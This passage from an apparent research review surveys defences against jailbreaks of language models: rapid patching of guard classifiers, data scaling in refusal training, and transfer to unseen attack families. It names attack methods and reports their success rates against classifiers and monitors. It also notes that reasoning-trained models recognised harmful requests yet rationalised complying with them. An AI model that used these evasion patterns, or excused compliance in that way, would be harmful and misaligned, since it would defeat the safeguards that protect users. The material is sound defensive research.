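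Averaged over three protected models, this reduced the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold and that of variants the classifier had not seen more than 15-fold. For ciphers, for instance, the training example used one encoding and the test used another. The variants were new versions of known families, so the experiment did not test a patch against an entirely new kind of attack.

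The imitations were essential. The average attack success rate across the familiar strategies and their variants was 12% when the single example was repeated, and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size in both cases, so the ninefold improvement came from variety. Using a stronger model to write the imitations had a smaller effect, cutting attack success by about 40% between the weakest model and the strongest, with some reversals in between.

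The patching method mattered most on variants of the attacks. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text filters that matched patterns in the observed attack. With one example per strategy, the filters cut the success of the same attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse than the fine-tuned classifier on variants. A trained classifier has some chance of recognising an attack's method, whereas a filter can recognise only its wording.

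Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether someone could study the patched classifier and find a way around it. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks to exploit it.

### A guardrail that keeps retraining

By 2026 Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security firm, was running a similar process on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the firm's guard classifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that is retrained each time a new threat gets past it. Some of these threats are new disguises, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. Others are new subjects, such as help with gambling, that the classifier had not been trained to block.

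A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours. Automated checks of the labels and the balance take another three hours, and training takes six.

The total is about 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs a corrective stage of reinforcement learning. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours of work per threat. The company releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

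The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the classifier misses harmful inputs and when it blocks harmless ones. The table covers six threats over six rounds.

| Threat, in order of training | Original version | Just before its round | Just after its round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
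| False claims that risk physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical disguises | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The classifier stayed effective against earlier threats in every round, with no score falling more than 1.5 points below its level when the classifier first trained on that threat. Scores on six general safety benchmarks changed little overall. Earlier rounds helped only modestly with threats the classifier had not yet trained on, so nearly all of the protection against each threat came from its own patch.

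The protections last because Sangfor starts each round from the base model and trains it on all the data kept so far. Training the current version further on just the newest threat could weaken its protection against older ones. Retraining would become slow if every round added a lot of data, but six rounds added at most about 17,000 examples to an original set of about 200,000. Six rounds are too few to show what happens after several hundred.

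Sangfor keeps the additions small by discarding examples that would teach the classifier little. The current version of the classifier judges each new example eight times, and the program keeps all the examples it classifies wrongly or inconsistently, plus a sample of the easy ones. For gambling, training on 2,740 selected examples gave a score of 98.6, compared with 97.3 for the full 4,000. For role play, 2,235 examples did as well as 4,000. In both cases, about a third or more of the generated data added nothing. Some easy examples were still needed, because training on the hard ones alone lowered the scores to about 90.

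Patches reduced false alarms as well as misses. The original classifier caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, and patching raised this to 99%. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, and patching cut those false alarms to under 2%.

These results come from Sangfor's own traffic, but Ming and colleagues also reproduced published attacks for the three disguises. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on these attacks, so the patches work beyond the company's own examples. Like Peng and colleagues, they did not test attackers who respond to each patch. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

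### How long an attack stays open

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples were weak in that language and produced poor ones, so staff took over after two failures. Fast patching therefore depends on a model that can imitate the attack well.

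It depends even more on noticing the attack. If new attacks arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per day and each stays open for $\tau$ days, the average number open at any moment is

$$L = \lambda\,\tau$$

Fifteen threats in two months is about one every four days. If each takes 16 to 24 hours to patch, an average of 0.16 to 0.25 attacks are open at any time. But this counts only the time after staff start to confirm a threat. If each attack circulated for a week before anyone noticed it, the average would be about two, and halving the training time would barely change it. After a certain point, better monitoring therefore reduces the number of open attacks more than faster training does.

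Peng and colleagues make the same point about timing and add that patching works well when each failure does limited harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do any damage, because the developer then has time to respond. Patching is inadequate when a single answer could cause great harm.

Anthropic's emphasis on universal jailbreaks follows from a similar judgement. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to build a weapon, so blocking most of those answers should prevent most of the harm. They estimate, using a simple model of a 50-step process, that the prototype would reduce an attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 100,000, even if the attacker did as well as their best participant. They offer this estimate only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption that each step succeeds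 or fails independently. A universal jailbreak could get an attacker past the classifiers at every step, and one participant in the public demonstration found such a jailbreak within a week.

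## How soon added safety examples stop helping

A hundred safety examples can be enough to stop a language model from answering most plainly worded harmful requests. Adding more examples barely improves results on a test made up of such requests, so a developer who ran no other test would have little reason to collect more data. On jailbreak tests, some models become much harder to jailbreak as the data grows tenfold while others hardly change, and what the examples teach seems to matter more than how many there are.

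### A curve with four points

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) provide one of the few curves with exact figures in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*. They fine-tuned four open base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with no earlier instruction or refusal training. Each training set combined 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers with 100, 300, 500 or 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer from an unsafe version of the same model.

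The harmful answers are examples of what to avoid. At each token of a harmful answer, training tries to make this quantity larger:

$$\Big\|\, \hat e_{y_t} - \sum_{w} Q_\theta(w)\, \hat e_w \Big\|^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token of the harmful answer, $Q_\theta(w)$ is the probability the model gives to token $w$, and $\hat e_w$ is that token's embedding, scaled to length 1. The quantity is small when the model gives high probability to the harmful token or to tokens with similar meanings, so increasing it discourages paraphrases of the harmful answer as well as its exact words.

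On 518 plainly worded harmful prompts, models trained with 100 harmful examples each gave 5 to 10 harmful answers, and those trained with 1,000 each gave 0 to 4. These counts are too close to zero to show whether the extra 900 examples helped.

Lu and colleagues also ran a jailbreak test modelled on PAIR, the rewriting attack. GPT-4o wrote the jailbreaks and scored the answers, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer got 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. They don't say which of their four models the results are for.

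| Harmful examples | Attack success | Points removed per 100 added examples | Scaling exponent since the row above | Failures removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | | | |
| 300 | 34.8% | 14.1 | 0.54 | 31% |
| 500 | 26.1% | 4.3 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 19.6% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 25% |

The exponent between two rows is the logarithm of the ratio of their success rates, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. For the first two rows, that gives

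$$b = \frac{\log(63.0/34.8)}{\log(300/100)} \approx 0.54$$

Each hundred examples in the last interval lowered the failure rate by less than a tenth as many percentage points as each hundred in the first. But the exponent held steady up to 500 examples and then dropped only moderately, so each doubling still removed at least a quarter of the remaining failures. A developer who saw only the third column might stop at 500 examples, while one who saw the last column would probably double the data again.

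The drop in the exponent may not be real, because it depends on a difference of about one request. The percentages match 29, 16, 12 and 9 failures out of 46 requests. If the exponent had stayed at 0.56, the model trained on 1,000 examples would have failed on about 8 requests instead of 9.

Four points also can't show whether attack success keeps falling toward zero or levels off above it. A power law through the first and last points has an exponent of 0.51 and misses each middle point by less than one request. A curve that levels off at 10% fits just as well. With 10,000 examples, the power law predicts attack success of 6%, and the curve that levels off predicts 12%. Telling them apart would take ten times as much data and a test set of about 200 requests.

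Lu and colleagues tuned the weight of the penalty separately for each dataset size, so the curve reflects changes in both the weight and the amount of data. The weight was roughly 6 to 11 times as large with 100 examples as with 1,000. Tuning it this way was a sensible way to get the most out of each set, but it probably helped the small sets most. The curve might have been steeper with a fixed weight.

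### The same prompts with safe answers

Lu and colleagues compared their method with Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, an earlier method that trains on safe answers to harmful prompts and is much closer to ordinary refusal training. For the comparison, they used the same training data but replaced the harmful answers with safe ones.

Training on more safe answers sharply reduced harmful responses to plain requests. Llama 7B gave 80 harmful answers out of 518 after training on 100 safe answers and 14 after training on 1,000, an exponent of about 0.76. The added examples helped much less against the jailbreaks, where attack success was 69.6% with 100 examples, 73.3% with 300, 63.0% with 500 and 60.0% with 1,000. The exponent from 100 to 1,000 examples is only 0.06, and at that rate halving attack success would take tens of thousands of times as much data.

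Adding examples of safe answers to plain requests made the model better at answering plain requests safely but had very little other effect. This pattern is expected if the remaining failures come from prompts unlike those in the training data. A scaling exponent therefore describes a particular combination of training method and test, so a developer can't apply a published exponent to another dataset.

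### When fifty examples are enough

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found an even earlier plateau. They studied models trained to reason through mathematics, science or programming problems, and found that this training made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT before reasoning training on 1,000 problems, and to 80% afterwards. In many cases its written reasoning contained a statement that the request was harmful, followed by an excuse for answering, such as that the user might be a security professional testing defences.

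Yong and Bach repeated the reasoning training with 50 extra examples, chosen at random from STAR-1, a published set of 1,000 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on mathematics and science.

The 50 examples contained only plain requests, but they also helped against jailbreaks. Rewording requests in the past tense succeeded 17% of the time, down from 89%. Two other attacks, one of which forces the model to begin with a compliant answer, succeeded on 14% to 15% of requests. In the hardest test, prompts from WildJailbreak, a 2024 collection that covers nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics, succeeded 20% of the time, down from 91%.

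A similar experiment with Llama 8B suggests that the other 950 examples may add little. The table compares its results with those of Lu and colleagues.

| Safety data | Test | Number of examples | Attack success | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on harmful answers | GPT-4o rewriting | 100 to 1,000 | 63.0% to 19.6% | 0.51 |
| Safe answers | GPT-4o rewriting | 100 to 1,000 | 69.6% to 60.0% | 0.06 |
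| Safety reasoning | Plain requests | 50 to 1,000 | 8.1% to 7.8% | 0.01 |
| Safety reasoning | WildJailbreak | 50 to 1,000 | 24.6% to 21.4% | 0.05 |

The last two rows are a looser comparison than the first two. STAR-1's safety training came after its reasoning training, whereas Yong and Bach mixed the two, so the number of examples may not be the only difference. Still, a twentyfold increase in data came with almost no improvement on either test. For comparison, Hu and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.32 when they went from one diffusion prompt per behaviour to 16, and Sharma and colleagues' classifiers kept improving over six doublings of their data.

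RECAP, a method that teaches models from examples of flawed reasoning, brought the WildJailbreak figure down to 11.3%, so the plateau at 21% to 25% is not a limit on what training can achieve. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training needs adversarial examples and not just more plain ones. Their results fit that conclusion, but they did not test it by adding jailbreaks to their training set.

### A quarter of the attack samples

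Adding more jailbreaks to the training data does not always keep helping either. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained on successful attacks and found that a fraction of them provided nearly all the benefit.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. The RASA method uses pairs of prompts in which the model refuses a plain harmful request but answers a jailbroken version of it. RASA finds the experts that the jailbreaks activate much more often than the plain requests do, and trains only those experts to refuse. It then trains the router to route the jailbreaks more like the plain requests.

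Liang and colleagues varied the share of their attack samples used for training on two models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In most cases, 25% to 50% of the samples gave about the same results as the full set, though results for persuasion-based attacks fluctuated somewhat. They plotted the results without giving exact figures, so a scaling exponent can't be estimated reliably.

Models trained on all the samples resisted nearly every new prompt made with the same attack. As in Lu and colleagues' test of plain requests, the results were too close to perfect to show a small benefit from more data. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can save money on samples of a known attack, but much weaker evidence about how the amount of data should grow when attacks are harder or more varied.

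### Why so few examples can work

The simplest explanation for why added safety examples soon stop helping is that the model can already refuse and needs only a little training to do so more often. Yong and Bach have the best evidence. When they asked the reasoning models whether StrongREJECT's requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, although they answered most of them when asked directly. The models could still identify harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with them.

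Yong and Bach also restored refusals without any new examples. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to judging a request harmful, and the model refused more often when they pushed the activations along it partway through the reasoning. The 50 training examples probably had a similar effect. In about 37% of the retrained model's safe answers, the reasoning still contained excuses for complying. Fifty examples could hardly have taught the model about every kind of harm in the test, but they could have made it less compliant in general.

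RASA relies on existing refusals, since each of its training pairs needs a plain request that the model already refuses. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work on a model with weak safety training. They also fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters in the ordinary way and found that much of the improvement came from the router. Attack success fell to 1% or less on all three attacks, but rose to between 39% and 46% when they forced the fine-tuned model to send each jailbreak through the experts that the original model had used. The fine-tuning evidently worked in large part by redirecting jailbreaks to parts of the model that already handled them safely, which may take far fewer examples than teaching a new behaviour.

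This explanation doesn't cover Lu and colleagues' base models, which had no refusal training to draw on. But their method sets an easier task, because any answer without harmful content passes the test, even if it isn't a proper refusal.

Easy tests are the other likely reason. If a test repeats the style of the training prompts, a model can do well by learning that style, which may take very few examples. In one check, Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts instead of the ones their method had selected. The random choice did just as well against the attack used in training, though it caused more over-refusal. If training randomly chosen experts is enough for a near-perfect score, the score can't show much about how well the training worked or how much data a better defence would need.

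If added examples stop helping early because the model already has the behaviour, the plateau is real and the developer can spend the money elsewhere. If the plateau appears only because the test is too easy, further data may still be making unmeasured attacks less likely to succeed. Yong and Bach's results partly support both explanations. Fifty examples restored most of the lost refusals, but the 4.9% success rate on plain requests greatly understated how often harder prompts would succeed.

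### Volume and variety

In most of these experiments, the larger set contains more of the same kind of example, so the results show the effect of volume. Liang and colleagues also varied the kinds of attack in the training set, using FlipAttack, which disguises the text of the request; DeepInception, which hides it in fiction; and persuasive rewriting. They tested OLMoE on StrongREJECT requests that were not in the training set.

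| Training attacks | FlipAttack success | DeepInception success | Persuasion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| FlipAttack only | 0% | 70% | 82% |
| All three | 1% | 3% | 13% |

Training on FlipAttack alone eliminated that attack but did almost nothing against the other two. More FlipAttack samples could not have improved the result on FlipAttack, and the data experiment gives little reason to think they would have improved the results on the others. Adding the other two attacks to the training data sharply reduced both. The mixed set may also have been larger, but its size probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a quarter to a half of the samples was usually enough for a single attack.

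Liu et al. and Peng et al. had already found large gains from using more varied examples while keeping their number roughly constant. None of these experiments measures how much data each kind of example needs, or how much one kind can replace another. A study of monitors measures this most carefully.

### How much data an activation probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied activation probes, the kind of small classifier used in Anthropic's latest cascade. Each probe was trained to detect either a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm a person, or a reply that follows the user's instruction.

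Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and tested the probes on 6,462 conversations from 14 sources. The main experiments used the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, and three smaller models served as a check. The writing models were given only the concept in one version, and also a description of the kinds of conversation in the test in another.

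The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Checkervarty counted a curve as flat once no further doubling of the data raised AUROC by more than 0.01.

With the detailed descriptions, the high-stakes curves flattened at 110 to 170 examples and the harmful-reply curves at 110 to 350. For instruction following, two of the four curves flattened at 350 and the other two were still rising at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 for the high-stakes probes, but by 0.08 to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

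To compare whole curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC with $n$ examples, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches and $k$ sets its steepness. At $n=m$ the fraction is exactly half of $U-L$, so $m$ is the number of examples that brings half of the total gain. The concept and the test source together accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in $\log m$. The choice of writing model, probe model and prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

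One possible explanation is that instruction-following is harder to recognise, so a probe needs more examples of every kind. "Difficulty" in the title refers to this, not to how hard individual attack prompts are. The other is that training on one kind of conversation doesn't help the probe with other kinds.

Checkervarty separated the two by training three sets of probes for each kind of conversation: one on that kind alone, one on a mixture of all kinds, and one on the mixture without that kind.

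| What the probe detects | Examples of one kind for half the gain | Mixed examples needed to match one of the right kind | Share of the gain without that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | about 1 | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 7 | about 2 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 11 | about 5 | about 67% |

Each kind was about equally easy to learn under all three concepts. The concepts differed mainly in how well examples of other kinds could substitute for it. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation could detect most of the others, while a probe trained to detect unjustified refusals was much worse at detecting replies that contradict a supplied document. On a logarithmic scale, this lack of substitution explained 79% of the gap in data needs between instruction following and the other two concepts when the conversations were generated, and 66% when they were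 real.

The instruction test had six kinds of conversation and the other two tests had four each, which could make them hard to compare. But the number of kinds matters only if one kind can't substitute for another, and the four kinds of high-stakes conversation looked as different from one another as the six kinds in the instruction test.

Checkervarty offers a rough rule for budgeting. Suppose a dataset covers $K$ kinds, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of $T$ on the others. The number of mixed examples needed to match one of the right kind is then approximately

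$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

With perfect transfer, $T=1$ and $R=1$, so any example is as good as any other. With no transfer, $T=0.5$ and $R=K$, so the developer needs separate examples of every kind. For real instruction-following data, $K=6$ and $T=0.59$, so the rule gives $R=5.1$, compared with a measured value of 4.7. The rule is less accurate on generated data, where it gives 3 for instruction following, compared with a measured value of about 5.

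### Where variety and adversarial examples helped

Variety helped the probes when it added kinds of conversation that the training set lacked. Combining the output of several writing models improved the high-stakes probes, but it made no difference to the harmful-reply probes and made the instruction probes worse. A developer who measures diversity by counting sources or wordings could therefore add variety that doesn't help.

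The adversarial examples followed a similar pattern. Checkervarty had language models search for conversations that the current probe misclassified, then retrained the probe and repeated the process ten times. Average AUROC rose by 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. The search helped most where the starting probe was weakest and where training on one kind of conversation was the poorest substitute for training on another. It may have worked by finding kinds of examples that were missing from the training data.

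Even so, adversarial search never beat the best ordinary generated set for the same concept. Describing the relevant kinds of conversation to the writing model did at least as well. This favours covering those kinds over using stronger attackers when the developer can list them in advance. Developers training against jailbreaks often can't, because an attacker may use a method nobody has described yet.

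The quality of the examples also limited performance. When Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations of one kind, they reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind. Probes trained on generated imitations levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more imitations did not close the gap. Better prompts for the generator, written from real samples, raised the final AUROC by up to 0.23 but barely changed how many examples the probe needed to get halfway to it. A plateau can therefore mean that the developer has enough examples of a kind, or that the generator is producing poor ones.

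### From probes to refusal training

There is no reason to expect the dataset sizes in this study, 110 and 590 examples, to apply to refusal training. A probe adds a thin layer of weights to a model that stays fixed, so it can learn from a few dozen examples and can't damage anything else. Refusal training changes the model itself, which then has to write a safe answer, stick to it and still answer harmless requests.

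The tests also differ, because no one in the probe experiments chose test conversations after studying the finished probe. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a gain of less than 0.01 could still matter to a guard classifier that must keep its false alarm rate to one in a thousand. The study covers only three concepts, so even the link between data needs and substitution rests on a small sample.

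The method is more useful than the numbers. A developer could label safety data by attack family and measure how much of the reduction in attack success remains when one family is left out. Liang and colleagues' single-attack experiments give a first indication of the result. For each attack on StrongREJECT, training on one of the other two attacks achieved between 0% and 42% of the reduction that came from training on the attack itself. By this measure, jailbreak families seem more like the kinds of instruction following than the kinds of high-stakes conversation. If so, a developer needs some data for every family, and adding more data for a family the model has already learned will seem to bring very poor returns.

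### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Nobody has published a test of refusal training that varies the number of examples and the variety of attacks independently. Researchers could run one on a single model. They could collect successful attacks from twelve families, hold out four families, and build training sets from the other eight. Each set would contain 250, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 examples drawn from one, two, four or eight families, for 16 combinations in all. The researchers would train a copy of the model on each set for the same number of updates, then compare the copies at the same rate of over-refusal.

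They could then fit the results with

$$A(n,v) = c + k\,n^{-b}\,v^{-a}$$

where $A$ is attack success on the four held-out families, $n$ is the number of examples, $v$ is the number of families in training and $c$ is the floor. If coverage matters most, $a$ will be large and $b$ close to zero. If volume still pays, $b$ will stay well above zero even with all eight families in the set. A high floor would mean that neither kind of spending reaches the held-out families, which would strengthen the case for separate classifiers and fast patches.

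The choice of families could affect the results, because one family may happen to resemble the held-out ones. Repeating each combination with three random selections would show how much the choice matters, except with all eight families, where only the examples can vary. A second version of the experiment could use only attacks that defeat the current model, and search for new ones as training proceeds. Comparing the two versions at the same $n$ and $v$ would measure what a stronger attacker adds beyond volume and variety.

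The design requires 96 training runs. Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE on four processors in about four minutes per round, so the runs would be manageable on a small model. Testing would take more work, because researchers need about 900 harmful requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 15% attack success. That is roughly 20 times as many requests as in Lu and colleagues' jailbreak test.

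## Whether robustness transfers to attack families absent from training

Adversarial training is far more useful if it also protects a deployed model against attack families that nobody has invented yet. Experiments can approximate this by leaving known families out of training. Researchers have tested attacks that differ from the training attacks to varying degrees, from a longer run of the same attack to a different method. Protection usually carries over to close variants, but the results for new families conflict.

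In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on other attacks never gave more than 42% of the protection that training on the attack itself gave.

### Small steps away from the training attack

Howe and colleagues tested classifiers trained against GCG, with the adversarial string at the end of the prompt, on attacks changed in several ways. The smallest change was a longer search. Training on attacks of up to 64 iterations also protected against attacks of 128 iterations, and models of all sizes improved at similar rates. The classifiers also resisted BEAST, which searches differently but still adds its string at the end. At every model size, better resistance to GCG came with better resistance to BEAST, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off in the range studied.

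BEAST is the weaker attack, though, and transfer from a weak attack to a strong one was much poorer. Training small models on RandomToken, which only tries random strings, reduced GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from learning that odd text at the end of a prompt is suspicious, while larger models need examples of more sophisticated attacks to improve further. If so, a developer can't train a capable model on weak attacks to save compute and expect it to withstand strong ones.

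Moving the adversarial string affected transfer more than changing the search method did. When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through a spam email instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string went at the beginning, robustness didn't transfer reliably at any model size. Howe and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model in the prefix test, so the exact curves are uncertain, but a failure at every size is unlikely to be due to chance.

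The prefix attack differs from a suffix attack more than it appears to a person, because these models process text from left to right. A string can only affect how the model processes the text after it, so a prefix can influence the rest of the prompt and a suffix can't. Training on suffixes may have taught the models to discount the last few tokens, which would not help against a prefix.

The model size needed for transfer also depends on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters withstood the attack with the slightly moved string on the spam task but not on the harder harmlessness task. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models can generalise to larger changes, which fits the results for the slightly moved string, but the prefix results don't yet show this.

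Tests on chatbots and guard classifiers also found useful transfer to attacks similar to those in training. Peng and colleagues' patches cut the success of new variants more than 15-fold, Anthropic's output classifier did slightly better on held-out techniques than on the full set, and fewer than half of GPT-Red's stronger held-out attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6. In all three cases, most of the held-out attacks were closely related to the training attacks or gave the classifier much the same input.

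### Evidence that new families need their own examples

If all jailbreaks worked through the same internal weakness, training against some of them should help against the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, 2025) tested this idea with 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods. They trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

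The probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five open models, and more than 80% of the time for three of them, on jailbreak methods included in their training. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best results came from Ministral 8B, the only model they describe as having had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the model's activations.

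The result is suggestive, but accuracy is a poor measure of transfer here. The probes were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, while the held-out sets seem to have kept each attack's natural success rate. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the best attack succeeded only 14% of the time. A probe could rank the prompts correctly and still have low accuracy because its threshold suited the training data but not the new attack. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have shown how well the probes still separated successes from failures.

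Kirch and colleagues also found that probes can help protect a model even when they predict poorly. They used the probes to push the model's activations away from the patterns associated with successful jailbreaks. With the best type of probe, average compliance with 100 plainly worded harmful requests fell from 21% to 4.8%, compared with 11.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same jailbreak data. The requests contained no jailbreaks, so something learned from jailbreaks did carry over. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

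Guard classifiers have a similar problem with unfamiliar failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own classifiers because nobody can be sure which failures are new to a commercial classifier trained on vast safety datasets. Their training set of about 85,000 conversations left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about using software tools.

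A classifier built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. It caught an average of 31.3% across the seven unseen kinds of unsafe conversation. Of these, it caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks, 82.7% of the replies in which the assistant tried to control the user, and none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether more varied training data would solve the problem. They trained seven classifiers, each with a different one of the missing kinds of failure added to its training set. For each kind, they counted the conversations caught by at least one of the six classifiers that had not trained on it. They compared this count with the performance of a single classifier trained on all six other kinds together. If variety helps a classifier generalize, the single classifier should catch failures that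 all six separate ones miss.

It did much better on scheming and hidden use of tools, but the two approaches performed about the same on most other kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. But their test may understate the benefit of varied data, because each of the six separate classifiers could raise false alarms on 1% of safe conversations, or up to 6% together, while the single classifier had to stay at 1%. The study also compares kinds of misbehaviour, most of which are not attacks, so it applies only indirectly to jailbreak families.

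Developers can depend less on transfer by flagging whatever looks unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues added two measures of unfamiliarity to the classifier's score: how improbable the text is under a language model trained on safe conversations, and how far the classifier's activations are from those for such conversations. The combination caught 70% of the unseen jailbreaks, up from 46.3%, although the average over all seven kinds rose only to 39.2%. It also flagged nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from the training data. With the activation measure alone, adding 20 Swahili examples cut these false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%. Developers can therefore correct such mistakes quickly, but they first have to notice each kind of harmless conversation that is wrongly flagged.

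### Evidence that protection can spread widely

The strongest recent evidence for broad transfer comes from Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*. Their method leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that let each token draw on information from earlier ones. For about a fifth of the heads, it learns when to strengthen or weaken the output:

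$$\hat o = \alpha\,o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\Big[\lambda \tanh\!\Big(\frac{q^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\Big)\Big]$$

Here $o$ is a head's output at one token, and $q$ is a normalised vector of length $d$ that determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. With $\lambda = \log 5$, the factor $\alpha$ can shrink an output to a fifth of its size or make it five times as large. The adjustment depends on the prompt, so a head can behave normally on a harmless request and differently on a harmful one.

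Obidov and colleagues trained this mechanism on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The target was a refusal based on how the model already refused for harmful requests, and the model's usual answer for harmless ones. They varied the kind of harmful example and tested five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters against nine types of attack, with 235 prompts for each. The table gives the share of prompts the models failed to reject, averaged over all five.

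| Harmful training examples | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 42.8% | 51.1% | 28.8% |
| 15 plain requests | 4.4% | 5.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 1.9% | 6.3% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 of each | 2.4% | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.4% |

The models rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on plain requests alone and 96.6% after training on the mixture of three families. Training on GCG gave 88% as much protection against human-written jailbreaks as training on those jailbreaks did, and training on human-written jailbreaks gave 98% as much protection against GCG as training on GCG did. The highest transfer Liang and colleagues found was 42%.

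The figures for all nine types make the transfer look broader than it was, because six are optimised strings from one family and another is plain harmful requests. The columns for human-written jailbreaks and PAIR are more informative, and they still show large reductions after training on plain requests alone.

The mixture probably did poorly on human-written jailbreaks because it had so few examples. Two of the five models accounted for nearly all of these failures, and the average failure rate fell to 1.7% with 20 harmful examples of each kind. The automated judge also disagreed with a human annotator on about 4% of answers to harmful prompts, so differences of a percentage point or two between rows may not be meaningful.

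A model can also appear to generalise by refusing harmless requests along with attacks. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same 30 mixed examples, models rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only about a quarter of ordinary requests. With AttentionSwitch, models trained on plain requests still answered 98.5% of ordinary ones.

The attacks in the table targeted the models before Obidov and colleagues added the defence. In a harder test, the researchers repeated the search against defended models that had been trained on plain requests. GCG's success rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1% and PAIR's from 6.2% to 18.5%. Both remained well below the undefended rates, so much of the transfer was real, but the original figures understated the remaining risk by a factor of two and a half to three.

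### Whether the training target matters more than the number of families

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the training changes. Liang and colleagues' RASA method repairs only the experts and routing that the jailbreaks in its training data use, so it would do little against an attack that uses other parts of the model. AttentionSwitch can adjust attention heads throughout the model, and its examples train the model to refuse harmful requests in general.

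DeepInception, the fiction-based attack, still succeeded 70% of the time after Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE on FlipAttack alone. It failed completely after Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on optimised suffixes of 20 tokens or more. Both training sets contained only one attack family, and neither contained DeepInception, so the number of families can't fully explain the difference. The models and training attacks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

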